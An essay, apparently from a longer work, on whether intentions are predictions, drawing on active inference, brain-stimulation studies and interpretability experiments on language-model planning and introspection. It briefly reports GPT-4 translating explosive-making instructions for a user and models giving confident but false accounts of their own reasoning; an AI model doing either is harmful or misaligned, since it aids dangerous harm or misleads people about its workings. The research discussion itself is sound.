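Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark think their theory doesn't need much of the usual psychology. In a paper with Sander Van de Cruys, they wrote that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes this as an example of what Clark calls a desert landscape, a picture of the mind that contains only predictions.

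One objection is that a hungry person could remove the prediction error without eating, by ceasing to expect to eat. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, attribute this challenge to the philosopher Colin Klein and report Clark's reply. Clark argues that predictions that keep us alive are so deeply ingrained that the brain gives them very high precision. A person keeps expecting her body to be at about 37 degrees even when she is cold, so she looks for a coat. Other predictions become more or less precise as circumstances change, which is why coffee can move Nora to act in the morning and leave her indifferent at night. Clark adds that theories with a separate store of utilities also have to explain why people want different things at different times.

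That is a fair answer to Klein, but it protects these predictions from the normal effect of experience. Suppose Nora's preferences were ordinary beliefs, based on ten mornings when she had six hot coffees, three lukewarm ones and one empty cup. Then she has ten empty cups in a row. The probability she gives to an empty cup should rise from 0.1 to 11/20, or 0.55. If her preferences matched these probabilities, then given a choice between a lukewarm coffee and a cup she knew was empty, she would now choose the empty cup about four times out of five. To avoid this, the model has to keep her preferences fixed while her expectations change. Preferences can still change more slowly. Kiverstein and colleagues include habits among the brain's protected predictions, and people can change habits such as drinking coffee.

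Yon and colleagues raise a different objection, that at the moment of action a single state can't represent both that Nora's hand is by her side and that she would like it to be on the mug. In these models, giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. But people follow their own movements closely. If something knocks Nora's arm mid-reach, she corrects it, and to do that her brain must represent both where her hand is and where it should be. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) raises the same problem about speakers, who hear and correct themselves as they talk.

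A defender can answer part of this. The spinal reflex compares the actual arm position with the predicted one, so it will resist a knock even when the brain is paying little attention to its senses. Brown and colleagues' model also becomes less certain about its sensations during a movement but still takes them into account. These replies work for small disturbances but are less convincing when someone moves the mug and Nora has to see this and change the prediction itself.

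Yon and colleagues also point to people with addictions who feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy, and to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect. One can describe both as conflicts between predictions, but only if those predictions have different functions.

The best defence of active inference is probably that its models already give them different jobs. The model of Nora keeps separate variables for most of what ordinary psychology separates:

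| In ordinary terms | In the model | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief that the covered cup is full | Probability of a state of the world | What she sees and feels |
| Her desire for hot coffee | Preferred probabilities of outcomes | Her needs and habits |
| Her leaning towards the covered cup | Probability of a plan | Expected free energy |
| Her intention to move her arm now | Predicted muscle signals | The plan she is following |

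This answers the complaint that the theory can't distinguish wanting from believing, but it gives up the claim that there is no essential difference between them. Yon and colleagues foresaw this, noting that models that predict further into the future make separate predictions about the world and about possible actions. They said they would welcome theorists calling these beliefs and desires, but added that the theory would then unify less of the mind than its proponents had hoped. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary, yet defines desire as a particular chain of inference that starts from a person's feelings and ends with how much weight she gives to each plan. That account explains what desire consists of and still gives it a distinct role.

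The theory removes motor commands and renames intentions as predictions. *Reflections on agranular architecture* (2013), which defends the theory, states that predicted muscle signals "serve as motor intentions" and suggests that "intentions" is a better word for them than "commands". This is more than a change of wording, because a command would specify the muscle forces, whereas a prediction of what the arm should feel leaves them to the reflexes.

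What keeps Nora to her choice is less clear. If she picked a plan at random, with a probability of 0.62 for the covered cup, and picked again ten times during the reach, she would choose the covered cup every time in fewer than 1 per cent of her attempts. Many versions of the theory solve this by treating her movement so far as evidence of which plan she is following. Once her hand is on its way to the covered cup, the probability of that plan rises and the reach becomes steadier. A reductionist should like this, since commitment then comes from belief. But if a colleague pushed her arm towards the other cup, that movement would also be evidence that she had chosen it. To ignore the push, she would have to know that she hadn't caused it, just as the model in the prize-or-frog problem needed information about why it had picked its box.

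### A wish to move, and a belief in having moved

One study offers a rough test, because it seems to have produced some of these states separately. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues described seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. The researchers applied an electric current to either the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, or the premotor cortex, further forward.

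Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong wish to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. Stimulating the left made them want to move their lips or talk. Nobody moved. Discover quotes a 76-year-old man who, when a researcher asked if he had moved, replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved. "My hand, my hand moved," a 42-year-old man said. Recordings from the patients' muscles showed no activity.

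Premotor stimulation had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes one patient who bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked if he had felt anything.

These results don't fit easily with the simplest version of active inference. With the stronger parietal current, patients were sure they were moving, but their muscles did nothing, so a confident belief that you are moving isn't enough to make you move. With premotor current, patients' muscles moved without their believing that they were moving. A defender can reply that only the motor cortex's predictions reach the spinal reflexes, and that a prediction elsewhere in the brain may produce an experience without a movement. This is reasonable, but it means that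 whether a prediction works as an intention depends on where it is and what it is connected to. An engineer would need to know the same things about the delivery robot's predictions, because its forecast of a skid must not reach its motors.

The findings are weaker evidence about whether an intention is a belief about the future. The man who wanted to roll his tongue didn't believe that he had moved it, but a reductionist would identify his intention with a belief that he was going to move it, and we can't tell from the reported answers whether he had that belief. It is also doubtful that he had an intention at all. Yong reports that patients used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to" unprompted. Someone who wants to lick his lips hasn't necessarily decided to, and the patients who felt these wishes didn't act on them.

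*Free will debates* (2010) adds that nobody tested whether patients could tell these feelings from their own intentions. The parietal cortex also may not have produced the feelings by itself. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* (2012) suggests that the stronger current probably activated connected areas too.

### Later evidence

The parietal result has not had a straightforward replication. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010), magnetic pulses through the skull produced a sense of movement when applied over motor and premotor areas, but not over the parietal cortex. The pulses lasted half a second, compared with four seconds of current in the surgical study, and those over the parietal cortex mostly targeted a different part of it. The experimenters also asked about a sensation of moving, not an intention to move.

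A much larger survey by Balestrini, Francione and colleagues is harder to dismiss. *Multimodal responses induced by cortical stimulation of the parietal lobe* reviewed 1,186 stimulations in 172 people with epilepsy. Its summary lists bodily sensations, movements, slurred speech, illusions and a changed sense of the body, but no wish to move. However, the survey used past clinical records, and a patient might not mention a slight wish to move his hand unless asked.

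The most direct challenge comes from stimulating the premotor cortex. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, asked 12 surgical patients to keep turning a small handle they couldn't see. Eight had to say "OK" each time they turned it without trouble and "stop" when something went wrong. The other four answered a question afterwards. Current in the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but patients reported that they were still turning the handle in eight of the nine trials where they spoke during the task and in all four where they were questioned afterwards. Current in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and muscles, also stopped the hand, but those patients noticed every time.

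| Study | Stimulation | What the body did | What patients reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Movement Intention* | Parietal, weaker | Stayed still | A wish to move |
| *Movement Intention* | Parietal, stronger | Stayed still | Having moved |
| *Movement Intention* | Premotor, at rest | Moved | Not having moved |
| Fornia and colleagues | Premotor, during a task | Stopped | Still moving |
| Fornia and colleagues | Somatosensory, during a task | Stopped | Having stopped |

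Fornia and colleagues offer two explanations of why the patients in the 2009 study denied moving. The premotor cortex may compare intended movements with actual ones, and those patients had no intended movement to compare. Alternatively, the current may have disabled the comparison itself. Either way, patients in both studies whose premotor cortex was stimulated believed what fitted their intentions. Those who had been turning a handle thought they still were, and those who had been lying still thought they hadn't moved. This is consistent with active inference, in which expectations can outweigh the senses, and with Grice's view that people infer what they will do from a separate state of willing. Fornia and colleagues caution that they tested few sites, and that these weren't quite the ones in the earlier study.

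Other areas seem to contribute to the experience of intending. Yong describes work by Itzhak Fried, who in 1991 stimulated the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, and produced urges that felt irresistible and foreign to the patient's will. Stronger currents produced movements. Patients stimulated in the parietal cortex described something more like their own wishes. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* (2017) notes that researchers still disagree about which region matters most for voluntary action.

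Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man with 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex. A computer detected when he was trying to close his hand, and electrodes on his arm then made the muscles contract. The researchers could therefore study intention without movement, by switching off the arm electrodes, or movement without intention. He watched a clock and reported when he had first intended to move. When his hand stayed still, activity in his motor cortex began on average 14 milliseconds after that reported time, give or take about 120. So the experience of intending isn't confined to the parietal cortex, at least in this man.

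His reports of when he intended to move also depended on whether the hand then closed. When it did, he placed his intention about 600 milliseconds before the movement. When it didn't, he placed it about 800 milliseconds before the hand would have closed. He gave these answers two or three seconds later, so he may have partly reconstructed the intention from its result.

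## A language model that plans a word before writing it

When a language model writes, a program samples each token from the model's forecast of the next token. That forecast is also the model's policy, as with the other sequence models, so the reductive view seems right for a single token.

The model's output contains no probabilities for later words, such as the one that will end the line. If the model has already chosen that word, the choice must be somewhere in its internal activity, where researchers can look for it and try to change it.

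### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected that the model had improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

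To read the model's activity, the researchers trained a second network that breaks it down into 30 million features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

That alone would be only a correlation, since the carrot and the rhyme might activate "rabbit" as a by-product that plays no part in the writing. So the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature and had the model write the line again. It wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The feature had therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, which changed from "like a starving", a phrase that prepares for an animal, to "a powerful". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* adds that when the researchers suppressed the rhyme instead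 of the word, the line ended in "jaguar".

The researchers also planted words by activating "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" planted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, they tried planting "green" at each token in turn, and it made a difference only at the line break.

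When a model chooses the last word of a line early and that word shapes the ones before it, the word does part of what Bratman's intentions do. But a planner who had settled on writing a couplet should have filtered out the planted word "green", because it doesn't rhyme with "light". The model instead gave up the rhyme and wrote a line that led up to "green". Perhaps the researchers planted the word too strongly for any filter to stop.

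The features were active only at the line break. A model like this doesn't recompute earlier positions, so it can use what it represented there when writing later words, but it can't revise it. In that respect the representation resembles an entry in an agent's to-do list, except that it never appears in the text. Planned words were found in only about half of the poems examined, either because the second network missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

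### Planning in open models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's internals, so in 2026 several groups tried similar experiments on models whose internals are public. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A model plans *forward* if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans *backward* if the same representation also causes it to write a context that prepares for the word.

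In their simplest test, reported in April 2026, a model needs to plan only one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The largest of the five Qwen-3 models they examined, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold often corrected models that had got it wrong.

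An agent that doesn't settle on a later word in time can get an earlier word wrong. For example, some of the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen models mostly began the second line without a plan and retrieved the rhyme from the first line when they were near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound that a model represented at the end of the first line, the rhyme switched about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The models showed forward planning but little backward planning, so they resemble the robot that recalculates at every moment more than the robot that stores a choice.

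*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) shows how misleading a correlation between a model's activity and a coming rhyme can be. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the line to the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). It rarely did so in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both models contained information about the rhyme at the line break but relied on the last word of the first line.

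*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, January 2026) reported planning in 23 open models, the smallest with only a billion parameters. One test takes a couplet the model wrote, removes the first line and the last word of the second, and has the model supply that word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line did help predict its ending. But a line can pass this test even if only its last few words lead to the rhyme, as "in the" leads to "night", so the test doesn't show that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the line.

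Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In the most direct test, published in September 2026, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B the entire line-break state of a poem with a different rhyme. The model switched to that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed. When Jacopin planted a single word at the line break, the model put that word at the start of the next line, rather than the end, in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the planted "around" and still ends on the poem's own rhyme. The model can keep that rhyme without a stored plan because the word it has to rhyme with is still in the text.

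There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B settle on an ending before they begin the line, but the evidence for the other models is weak or negative. Size can't fully explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

If a model has something like an intention, it might be able to tell the words it meant to write from words that someone else inserted in its response. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) describes a test of this on Claude models. The experimenter asks the model to read a sentence and answer with whatever word comes to mind, but fills in the answer with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks the model whether it meant to say that word or said it by accident.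 Models usually reply that it was an accident.

In the crucial condition, Lindsey inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. The pattern came from the model's own activity when it was about to talk about bread. The model then accepted "bread" as the word it had intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

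Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. To control for the disturbance itself, Lindsey also planted the pattern for some other word. Planting the right pattern *after* the forced word didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just responding to the pattern being active when it answered. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. The drop in disowned words was significant when Lindsey planted the pattern in layers slightly past the middle of the network. It was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller in many of the other models.

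The model's reply therefore depends partly on what it was representing before "bread" appeared, and not only on whether the word suits the sentence. The surgical patients who were turning a handle made a comparable mistake when they reported a movement they had intended but hadn't made.

Lindsey suggests that the model checks how likely its answer was, given its earlier predictions. He calls these predictions "intentions" because the model goes on to write what it predicts. This is close to the reductive view. But the experiment doesn't test whether these predictions are intentions, because the planted pattern could have been an intention to say "bread", an expectation that "bread" would come next, or just a strong association with bread. Lindsey also warns that the tests used very few question wordings and put the models in a situation that never occurs in training.

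Newer work has studied how well models detect forced text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), experimenters told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50 per cent chance that they had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to judge whether they had. Their instructions suggested looking for abrupt changes of style, which an outside reader could also notice, so the model could answer correctly without any record of what it had meant to say. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 detected forced text less often when the question didn't name the technique, and considerably more often when the prompt was fuller. A model's failure to disown a word may therefore depend as much on how the question is asked as on the model's memory of what it was about to say.

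### Answers that are still open

A model that hasn't finished reasoning may have several answers open to it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for traces of these alternatives in Llama-3.2 3B as it worked through multiple-choice problems. They used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which has a model finish its text many times from each token and counts how often it reaches each answer.

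In one problem, a bookseller makes a 10 per cent profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3 per cent profit. The model worked out the cost correctly and wrote "Now, we can calculate the", and then the program drew the token "loss". After that token, the likely answer shifted sharply from a 3 per cent profit to a 3 per cent loss.

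Zur and colleagues tried to push the model back to the right answer by altering its activity. This worked fairly well until the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across the tokens of this example, the push's success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached the right answer without it. They examined only four problems this way.

A single sampled token seems to have determined the outcome. The model then continued as though the text had been heading for a loss, much as the model with the two boxes treated its own pick as evidence of where the prize was. An agent that had decided on "profit" should have corrected the word. The example therefore shows the direction of fit of a forecast, though this small model may not have decided on anything.

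The researchers also tested whether Llama's activity encodes which answers are still open. They trained one simple probe to predict the spread of possible answers from Llama's activity at each token, and another to predict it from the activity of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text. Averaged over ten problems, the error was 0.11 for Llama's activity and 0.19 for Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer. Gemma's activity thus gave about nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing that Llama's did. Llama's small advantage may exist only because it is the larger model and encodes the text better.

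If the advantage is real, Llama has something like explicit uncertainty about what it will write, but nobody has shown that it uses this information. Moreover, the uncertainty was about the result of a sum. Like the program that bets on a digit of pi, the model had several possible outputs but did not compare them as actions it might choose.

### What models say they will do

If these internal states were ordinary human intentions, one might expect models to be able to report them. Lindsey reviews several studies of whether models can predict their own behavior. Laine and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and a few others predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, every model they tested was only slightly better than chance at predicting which rule it would follow. This second result is more relevant here because a model can't tell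 from the situation alone which rule it will follow.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior and found that each model predicted itself better than other models trained to predict it. Song and colleagues object that models are generally good at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. A model could therefore predict itself well without looking at a plan.

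These studies compare a model's predictions with its later behaviour, not with its internal states. The closest thing to a rate of agreement between a model's reports and its internal states comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity and asked them whether he had and what it was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported an injected thought. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 replies out of 50 suggested that it had noticed. The rate for plans a model forms by itself could be higher or lower.

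In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated this experiment on large open models in March 2026. The models could detect that something was wrong but often named the wrong concept, favouring common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms, and traced the ability mainly to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The forced-word result doesn't seem to come from the same ability, because it depended on planting the matching word and was strongest in a different layer.

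Models can also give a confident account of a process that didn't occur. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but one part of the network had estimated the sum's rough size while another worked out its last digit. An engineer who wants to know whether a model has settled on "rabbit" should therefore look at its internal activity before asking it.

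### An intention or a useful forecast

On one reading, the "rabbit" feature at the line break is a forecast of how the next line will end. One of the researchers gives an example in the discussion under *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model can predict "An" only if it has already predicted that "astronomer" will follow. Models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and guessing how a poet's line will end helps to predict its middle. The same feature would therefore be useful to a model that only predicted text and never wrote any.

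The interventions are compatible with this. If the model predicts the middle of the line from a forecast of its end, suppressing the forecast will change what the model predicts and therefore what it writes. Planting "green" would be like planting a false belief that the line will end in "green".

On the other reading, we should judge the feature by what it does now, whatever it was first useful for. It settles the last word and guides the choice of the earlier ones, and the line ends in "rabbit" partly because the model represented "rabbit" in advance. This description fits an intention quite well, but it also fits a self-fulfilling forecast, so even a perfect demonstration of backward planning wouldn't decide between the two readings.

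A variation on the forced-word experiment could help separate intention from expectation. The experimenter would record the model's activity when it is about to say "bread" by its own choice, and again when it has learned that the experimenter will insert "bread" whatever it would have said. The model should expect the word equally in both cases. The experimenter would then plant each recording in a new conversation and force "bread" there without warning. If both recordings make the model accept the word as one it meant, its judgement rests on expectation alone. If only the first does, the model distinguishes a word it is choosing from one it only expects.

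A reductionist could still call that difference a belief about who chose the word. An experimenter could use the couplets to test whether the state also follows different rules from a belief. Once "rabbit" is active, the experimenter would force the second line to begin "His hunger was a powerful", which favours "habit". In one version, the model would continue writing the line. In the other, it would predict the continuation after being told that an exact copy of itself is writing it. The model would have the same evidence about the last word in both versions. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break in each version would measure how much the rest of the line still depends on it.

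If the plan is only a forecast, the forced words should weaken its influence equally in both versions. If the plan influences the writer more than the reader, and the writer still returns to a rabbit, something other than evidence is sustaining the plan. Equal results would be harder to interpret, because a good reader would predict how the writer gets back to the rabbit. Such results would show that a forecast is enough to explain the behavior, but not that the writer has no intention.

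### Intention without a store

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that makes it unnecessary to look for "rabbit" inside the model at all. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some alternative would be at least as good for it:

EU(action) ≤ EU(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

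Under the full definition, several outcomes can together give the agent its reason. The definition then requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative good enough, which excludes side effects.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 60 to him and the insurance pays 100. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, because he would then have 160 instead of 100, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn the garage if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, because leaving the garage alone would still be worth only 60. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car. The definition also works for the man at the pump, who would go on pumping for his pay even if the household were certain to be poisoned some other way.

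When an observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs or goals, Ward and colleagues recommend guaranteeing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that this test agrees with the first definition if the agent always responds optimally to such a guarantee and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. They tried the test on GPT-4, with a user who thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get him an ambulance.

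The test can give the wrong result when the guarantee also conveys other information. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive for a user, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make the explosive. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

The definition doesn't require a stored intention, or even a plan that lasts from one moment to the next. AIXI could satisfy it, although it recalculates its choice at every step. So a reductionist can use the definition to talk about what agents intend without adding a store of intentions to their architecture. But Ward and colleagues define only the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future, the kind that Bratman's planners keep.

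One could apply their test to the couplet by telling the model that an editor will replace its last word with a suitable rhyme. If the model then stopped leading up to "rabbit", it had been choosing its words partly to get the rhyme. But the test wouldn't show whether the model had settled on a rhyme at the line break, because a model that started looking for one a few words before the end could also pass.
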